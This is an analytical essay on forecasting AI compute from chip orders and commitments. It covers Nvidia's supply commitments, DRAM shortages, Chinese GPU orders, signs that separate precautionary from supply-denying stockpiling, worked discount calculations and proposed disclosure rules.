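Nvidia's schedule of commitments falls from $203 billion in fiscal 2028 to $92 billion in fiscal 2029 because the company hasn't signed most of its contracts for the later years. In July the figure for fiscal 2028 was only $87 billion, so the drop doesn't mean that Nvidia expects its purchases to halve. That far ahead, an analyst has to rely on trends and on assumptions about things that no order has fixed.

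New chip generations change how much compute an order represents. *Совокупная мощность ИИ-чипов выросла за год в 4,6 раза (2026)*, a report on Epoch AI's work, reports that moving from Nvidia's H200 to the GB300, a B300 combined with a central processor, multiplied each GPU's capacity for running AI agents by 8. The next step, to Rubin, should multiply it by about 2.2. An analyst who expected Rubin to repeat the previous jump would overestimate its capacity almost fourfold. These capacities are calculated, and in a test with one large model, Kimi K3, the GB300 reached about half of its calculated speed.

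Prices are just as hard to extrapolate. Nvidia says each generation of its equipment at the PORTS-Pike site in Ohio could involve about 1.5 million GPUs and $150–200 billion of revenue. That is $100,000–133,000 per GPU, including networking and other equipment. An analyst who divided $150 billion by the B300's price of about $43,000 would expect 3.5 million GPUs, more than twice Nvidia's figure.

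The GPUs will also be more powerful, so the error in compute is smaller than the error in units, and may even be in the opposite direction. Epoch AI finds that the GB300 cost about 5.5 times as much as Nvidia's P100 did in 2016, after inflation, but delivered roughly 200 times the performance, so performance per dollar rose about 50% a year. If that rate slowed to 30%, a dollar would buy 2.9 times as much compute after four years, instead of 5.1 times. Price increases within a generation matter too. Nvidia plans new prices for fiscal 2028, and if they average 10% higher, its 75% revenue growth would mean only 59% growth in products sold.

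A lack of financing could stop the orders. Understanding AI reports that Amazon, Google, Meta and Oracle now spend more on long-lived assets than their businesses generate in cash, a first for Google in its 22 years as a public company. In June, Epoch AI's *AI data centers* projected that the combined spending of the five hyperscalers would overtake their operating cash flow in the third quarter of 2026. Nvidia's average wait for payment also rose from 45 to 60 days in a single quarter, because it gave some large customers with good credit more time to pay. A forecast for 2029 therefore depends on lenders and shareholders continuing to pay for a buildout that the companies can no longer fund from their own cash.

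Orders placed today can do little to change the limit that factories set on output, so forecasters who look as far as 2030 tend to start from what the equipment could produce. EU 2031's *Compute Forecast* takes the AI Futures Project's more recent forecast of 300 gigawatts of AI compute by 2030 and extends it to 373 gigawatts in 2031. It compares this with the output of about 700 extreme-ultraviolet lithography machines, which print the finest patterns on advanced chips. In theory, those machines could produce another 780–870 gigawatts of compute between 2026 and 2031, though the forecast notes that shortages of HBM, packaging or other components would keep actual output far below that. The lithography limit therefore rules out only very high forecasts, and current orders give almost no guidance about the wide range below it.

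## How can an analyst correct a forecast for stockpiling?

The right correction depends on whether suppliers are sold out. Over a year or two, the number of accelerators made is roughly the smaller of two quantities:

accelerators made ≈ min(what factories can make, what buyers will really take)

In the short run, inflated orders change neither how many accelerators buyers need nor how many factories can make. Suppose buyers need 120,000 accelerators but order 240,000. If factories can make only 100,000, they will make 100,000, as they would have if buyers had ordered only what they needed. If factories can make 200,000, they will sell about 120,000, but an analyst who trusts the order book will expect 200,000.

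When suppliers are sold out, an analyst should estimate the total from factory output and use orders only to divide it among buyers. Inflated orders make that division unreliable, because the buyer who exaggerates most seems to get the most. They also mislead suppliers about how many factories to build, so the estimated total can be wrong two or three years later, when the new factories open and the extra orders disappear.

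When suppliers have spare capacity, both the order book and estimates based on factory capacity overstate the total immediately. The analyst then has to estimate what buyers will use, based on their budgets, their customers' spending and the power available at their sites.

### Are suppliers sold out?

The answer can differ between components. DRAM was clearly sold out in the third quarter of 2026. TechRadar's *Memory price skyrockets* cites a Counterpoint estimate that DRAM revenue was 369% higher than a year earlier, from selling only about 4% more memory. If both figures compare the same two quarters, the average price rose to about 4.5 times its earlier level.

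Chinese cloud companies then cut their planned 2027 purchases of server DRAM and solid-state drives. Taiwan People News' *DRAM漲價恐提前反轉 為何阿里巴巴、騰訊成變數？* (2026) reports TrendForce's finding that North American cloud companies took up most of the DRAM this freed, so the cut mainly changed who would get it. They did not take up all the drives, so the cut reduced total demand for those. An analyst who missed the Chinese cut would have forecast total DRAM demand almost correctly but overestimated storage demand.

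Orders can also far exceed output. Nvidia might fill only 5–10% of Chinese orders for more than 3 million graphics cards, or roughly 150,000–300,000, according to a Reuters report cited in *Nvidia blames “outdated” curbs as China orders $35bn of RTX PRO 5500s* (Stan, 2026). A month later, Bloomberg put the orders at about 6 million cards, worth $70 billion, and the buyers expected tens of thousands within four months, according to The Standard's *Nvidia China clients to get 1pc of ordered RTX chips*. One large buyer estimated internally that about 700,000 cards, or 12% of the total, would be delivered by the end of 2027, according to World Journal's *只能等？中企訂600萬顆Nvidia晶片 預料未來4個月只來1%*.

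Bloomberg counted more companies than Reuters, which explains some of the increase. Over-ordering, which shortages encourage, may explain some of it too. Neither matters much for a forecast of deliveries, because deliveries depend on how much factory capacity Nvidia gives to this card instead of to its more profitable chips. Only the first two batches, of a few thousand cards and then tens of thousands, had confirmed dates.

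AI compute can still grow when chip supply is sold out, because AI companies can outbid other industries. Chiam and colleagues estimate that moving a quarter of the 3-nanometre wafers planned for smartphones in 2026 to AI would yield logic for about 700,000 more Rubin GPUs, or 1.5 million of Google's seventh-generation TPUs. A 25% fall in consumer device shipments would release memory equal to nearly 80% of the year's HBM demand in gigabytes. But HBM takes about three times as many wafers per gigabyte as ordinary DRAM, so the released wafers would meet only about a quarter of that demand. They expected consumer shipments to fall by 10–15%, which would release much less.

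The shortage is also expected to end. In its main forecast, TrendForce expects contract prices for ordinary DRAM to level off in the second half of 2027 and fall from early 2028. If server demand slows early, prices could start falling in the last quarter of 2027. Spot buying was already weak in November 2026. An analyst can therefore start from factory output when forecasting 2027, at least for memory, but for 2028 it is safer to start from what buyers will actually use.

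### Signs of each motive

An analyst who suspects that an order is too large can compare it with the buyer's other behaviour. The table lists the behaviour to expect under four explanations for the order.

| Sign | Real need | Precaution | Phantom orders | Denial |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Matching purchases of other parts | In proportion | The scarce part runs ahead | Few or none | The scarce part runs far ahead |
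| Inventory days (how long the stock would last) | Steady, or up before a product launch | High | Low, since the goods never arrive | High |
| Resale and rental prices | High while demand lasts | High; the buyer may sell its surplus | High, then a sharp fall as buyers cancel | High; the buyer refuses to sell or rent out its surplus |
| Cancellations | Few | Few | Many, once supply eases | Few while rivals are short |
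| Contract terms | Firm | Firm and long | Easy to cancel, little paid in advance | Firm and long, perhaps with limits on sales to rivals |
| Power secured | For most of the order | For most of it, but later | For a small part | Not for the surplus |

Matching purchases are useful because a buyer rarely spends money on parts for machines it doesn't expect to get. TrendForce attributes the Chinese companies' cut in solid-state drive purchases to worry that GPUs would not arrive. The companies were therefore planning for far fewer GPUs than they had ordered. That is a reason to discount the order of 6 million cards, even though the companies' need for computing power is real.

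An analyst can also compare a buyer's orders with the power it will have to run them. OpenAI's 2025 memory target of 900,000 wafers a month fails this check, because Stargate's planned 10 gigawatts could use only a small part of that memory. The check works less well when a buyer isn't stockpiling but its site is late, since its chips will also have no power for a while.

An analyst needs to know why orders were cancelled before interpreting the cancellations. The large Chinese orders that Nvidia hoped for in 2025 and never received would look like phantom orders in a table of bookings, but genuine buyers can also drop out when a government blocks imports.

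### Precaution and denial look alike

Three of the six signs are especially poor at separating precaution from denial, and there are recent data on each of them.

#### Inventory days

This measure divides a company's stock by its cost of sales and expresses the result in days:

inventory days = inventory ÷ quarterly cost of sales × 91

In July 2026 Nvidia had $31.6 billion of inventory and a quarterly cost of sales of $24.1 billion, which gives 119 days. A year earlier the figure was 106. The total hides a bigger change in what Nvidia was holding. Hsiao (2026), in *Nvidia's inventory build shifts upstream as memory costs bite*, calculates that raw materials and unfinished chips rose from 42% of the inventory to 78%. Applied to the totals, those shares give the following:

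| | July 2025 | July 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Raw materials and unfinished chips | 44 days | 93 days |
| Finished goods | 61 days | 26 days |

Nvidia was shipping finished chips faster than before, which is a sign of strong demand. Its stock of parts had more than doubled relative to sales. Nvidia says it was preparing to launch Rubin, and Hsiao adds that it was committing early to buy scarce memory. Its stock of parts would have grown in the same way if it had been trying to keep memory from AMD.

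Growth also inflated Nvidia's days of inventory, because the company was stocking up for a larger quarter. Dividing the July 2026 inventory by the next quarter's cost of sales, about $29 billion, gives 98 days instead of 119.

#### Contract terms

Memory buyers used to rely on informal promises. Hindustan Times' *The Mad Dash For Memory Chips* cites a Citi analyst who says buyers and suppliers now want binding contracts of up to five years, with 25–30% of the cost paid in advance. Those terms make phantom orders unlikely.

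An analyst can learn little about a buyer's motive from an offer of a long-term agreement or financial guarantee, because nearly every buyer offers them. Tom's Hardware's *Electronics manufacturers set up memory 'war rooms'* reports a portfolio manager's claim that Elon Musk offered Samsung a long-term agreement and a financial guarantee for new factories, and that Samsung's chairman replied that everybody else was offering the same.

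Rental contracts in China have changed in a similar way. In October 2026, a five-year lease on an eight-GPU H200 server cost a record 132,000 yuan a month there, about 3% more than a similar offer in the same region. Shanghai Metals Market's *A100 monthly rental prices catch up, H200 long-term contract leasing exceeds 130,000* says that customers used to sign long leases to fix a price but now sign them mainly to secure volume. A cautious customer would do this in a shortage, but so would a company trying to keep capacity from others.

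#### Rental prices

Kress told investors in November 2026 that customers renewing multi-year rentals of Nvidia's older Hopper GPUs had agreed to pay up to twice the original rate, and that rents for the B300 had risen more than 60% since its launch (Observer's *Even Nvidia’s Rivals Are Buying Jensen Huang’s Rubin Chips* (2026)). Nvidia benefits from the impression of strong demand, but the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz, using data from Ornn, also found that rents had risen since January for every Nvidia chip it tracked. The increase was much smaller for the old A100.

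The exact size of the rent increases is less clear. Asianet Newsable's *NVDA Stock Ticks Higher Overnight* says that H200 rents rose 160% and H100 rents 35%. *ИИ возвращает в строй старые видеокарты Nvidia* (2026) gives 143% and 54% from the same firm. The second pair may be measured against a path of steady depreciation, because Asianet Newsable says that rents were 9–143% above such a path, and 9% and 143% are the smallest and largest increases in the Russian article.

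The quoted price also depends on its source. In mid-October 2026, an index of actual transactions put an H100 at $2.74 an hour, while the median advertised rate was $3.53, 29% higher, according to EconoTimes' *H100 Rental Measures Diverge, With Transactions at $2.74 an Hour* (2026).

Rents can also mislead an analyst about the direction of the market. According to the Russian article, H100 and B200 rents fell in the first quarter of 2026 to about 23% below their January level, which an analyst could have mistaken for the start of a glut. But in March, Chiam and colleagues reported that on-demand GPU rental prices were still rising, and that every small cloud company they asked had already committed all its clusters. By autumn, rents had clearly risen on every measure.

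High rents make a large surplus of chips for hire unlikely. But there could still be a large surplus in warehouses, because storing chips reduces the supply for hire and pushes rents up. This is true whether the owner is storing them as a precaution, waiting for an electrical transformer, or trying to keep them from rivals.

#### What could tell them apart

An analyst can most easily rule out stockpiling meant to deny supply to competitors by checking the company's size. Tom's Hardware reports that Apacer, a Taiwanese maker of memory modules, has taken out loans to buy any chips that become available, and that other small firms buy lots of five or twelve chips from online listings. These firms are much too small to raise their competitors' costs, so denial is not a plausible motive. Their buying also shows that hoarding is normal in a shortage, so hoarding by a large company is weaker evidence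 of denial than it might seem.

When a company is large enough to affect the market, the strongest evidence of why it is stockpiling is behaviour that insurance against shortages wouldn't explain. For example, its contract might forbid a supplier to sell to a named competitor, or it might refuse good offers for spare memory that none of its sites could use. Outsiders rarely see such contracts or refusals.

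### A worked discount

The illustrative calculation below starts from a company's announcement that it will install 1,000,000 accelerators by a certain date, of which 400,000 are under contract and 600,000 under letters of intent.

| Step | Accelerators |
|---|---|
| Contracts: 90% of 400,000 delivered | 360,000 |
| Letters of intent: 30% of 600,000 delivered | 180,000 |
| Total delivered | 540,000 |
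| Left after the buyer stores 10% | 486,000 |
| **Running, if 80% of those have power** | **about 389,000** |

Some of these percentages have better support than others. The 90% for contracts is close to the share of Nvidia's peak supply commitments in 2022 that proved useful, about 88%, although those commitments were for parts. The 80% for power is at the favourable end of Epoch AI's estimates of how much sold compute is running. There is no comparable evidence on how much buyers store.

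The weakest assumption is the 30% for letters of intent, because nobody keeps a public record of how many lead to deliveries. Nvidia seems to have used zero for one large agreement. In December 2025 it said that it had not completed its agreement with OpenAI and that its bookings excluded any purchases OpenAI might make, according to TechRadar's *The AI infrastructure paradox*.

The next table changes one assumption at a time.

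| Assumption | Low and high values | Accelerators running |
|---|---|---|
| Letters of intent delivered | 0% to 60% | 259,000 to 518,000 |
| Deliveries with power | 60% to 95% | 292,000 to 462,000 |
| Deliveries stored | 20% to 0% | 346,000 to 432,000 |
| Contracts delivered | 80% to 100% | 360,000 to 418,000 |

The letters alone can raise or lower the forecast by a third, so an hour spent finding out whether a letter has become a contract is more useful than refining the estimate of the buyer's stockpile.

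The assumptions move together. In a downturn, buyers would drop most letters, break more contracts and store more of what arrives, but the remaining chips would be easier to power. If 75% of contracts and 5% of letters are delivered, 25% of those chips are stored and 90% of the rest are powered, about 223,000 accelerators run. In a boom, with 95% and 50% delivered, 5% stored and 70% of the rest powered, about 452,000 run. Because power partly offsets the other changes, combining the worst value of every assumption would give too low a figure.

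This discount is for one buyer and should not be applied to the world total while suppliers are sold out. In the first table, 460,000 of the announced accelerators never reach this buyer. If other customers are waiting, the supplier sells those chips to them, and the world total barely changes. If supply is slack, nobody makes the chips. About 151,000 other accelerators exist but are stored or unpowered, so a forecast for a year later should add most of them back.

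### How likely is denial?

An analyst can also estimate the chance that a large order is meant to deny supply to rivals. Suppose that 10% of unusually large orders have that aim. Suppose too that some sign, such as buying a scarce part well beyond the buyer's known plans, appears in 80% of denial cases and 30% of the others. Out of 100 such orders:

- 10 aim at denial, and 8 of those show the sign.
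- 90 have other explanations, and 27 of those show the sign.

Of the 35 orders that show the sign, 8 (about 23%) aim at denial. The sign more than doubles the probability of denial, but an innocent explanation is still about three times as likely. Analysts can easily confuse the 23% with the 80% of denial orders that show the sign.

These inputs are also illustrative, and the result depends heavily on them:

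| Starting probability of denial | Sign appears in 30% of other cases | Sign appears in 60% of other cases |
|---|---|---|
| 2% | 5% | 3% |
| 10% | 23% | 13% |
| 25% | 47% | 31% |

The right-hand column probably fits a severe shortage better, because many ordinary buyers hoard during one. The starting probability is harder to defend. Proven cases of buying up supply to hurt rivals are rare, which suggests it should be below 10%, but successful attempts might never be discovered.

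Adding more signs helps less than it appears to. If an analyst found a second sign that also appeared in 80% of denial cases and 30% of the others, and treated it as independent, the probability of denial would rise from 23% to 44%. But long contracts and full warehouses both follow from the same shortage, so a company that shows one will often show the other whatever its motive. One sign that is rare outside denial cases is worth more than several common ones. If a contract clause barring sales to competitors appeared in 40% of denial cases and only 1% of the others, finding one would raise the probability from 10% to about 82%.

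The buyer's motive for stockpiling usually matters little to a forecast of compute. In the worked discount, the buyer stores 54,000 accelerators. If there is a 23% chance that it intends to keep them idle permanently, the expected loss is about 12,000 accelerators, which is much smaller than the uncertainty over the letters of intent. Motive matters much more to a competition authority, or to a rival deciding whether to sign its own contracts early.

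### Which disclosures would help?

The easiest improvement would be for companies to state, with each announced deal, whether anyone is obliged to buy, how much, by when, and what it would cost to withdraw. Securities regulators, such as the US Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), could require this of listed companies. The rule might not cover private AI companies, but their chip suppliers and landlords are often listed and could report the same deals.

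Nvidia's table of commitments is a good model for disclosure by other chip designers. It divides obligations by the year they fall due and separates supply from cloud services, leases and investments. But it gives one dollar figure for all supply, so outsiders can't tell higher memory prices from more memory. Adding the number of gigabytes and wafers would let them, and adding the share of orders Nvidia can cancel would show how firm the commitments are. The SEC or the Financial Accounting Standards Board could ask every large chip designer for the same table. Companies would object, fairly, that it reveals their prices to suppliers and competitors, but reporting in wide bands or after a delay of a few months would protect most of that information.

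Companies could disclose in their inventory notes how much of the stock is memory. They don't, so Epoch AI has to assume the share. It estimates that Nvidia's raw materials in January 2026 included enough HBM for 200,000 to 460,000 B300s. If Nvidia disclosed the amount, analysts could use that number instead of a range.

For running compute, the most useful disclosure is electrical power. OpenAI is the only leading AI developer that has published its capacity over several years in these terms, at about 0.2 gigawatts at the end of 2023, 0.6 a year later and 1.9 at the end of 2025. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026) estimates each developer's compute at the end of 2025, in H100-equivalents:

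| Developer | Estimate | 90% range | High end ÷ low end |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 1.74 million | 1.25–2.19 million | 1.7 |
| Google DeepMind | 1.58 million | 1.01–2.55 million | 2.5 |
| Anthropic | 1.19 million | 0.84–1.72 million | 2.0 |
| Meta Superintelligence Labs | 1.00 million | 0.61–1.64 million | 2.7 |
| SpaceXAI | 0.62 million | 0.55–0.70 million | 1.3 |

OpenAI's range is narrower than those of the Google and Meta labs, whose parent companies don't reveal how they divide their chips between the labs and everything else. SpaceXAI's is the narrowest, probably because it runs most of its chips at a few large sites that outsiders can study. Energy regulators could collect data on the power each site draws, and Ofgem's proposed milestones for British data centres would require evidence that developers are buying equipment. Neither would show which lab uses a site's computing power,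 so only the companies can supply that information.

Duplicate orders are harder to detect. Samsung, SK Hynix and Micron could find them by comparing order books, but they have a history of fixing DRAM prices and should not share customer data with one another. A government agency could do the comparison and publish only the total. The US Commerce Department is a good candidate because its rules on H200 exports already depend on whether enough capacity remains for American customers.

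Evidence of a buyer's motive for stockpiling will probably never appear in public accounts. Competition authorities can demand contracts and internal messages in confidence, as the US Federal Trade Commission did for its study of partnerships between cloud companies and AI developers. A similar study of memory and packaging purchases could look for contract clauses that restrict sales to competitors, and for messages in which buyers discussed their rivals' supply when deciding how much to order.
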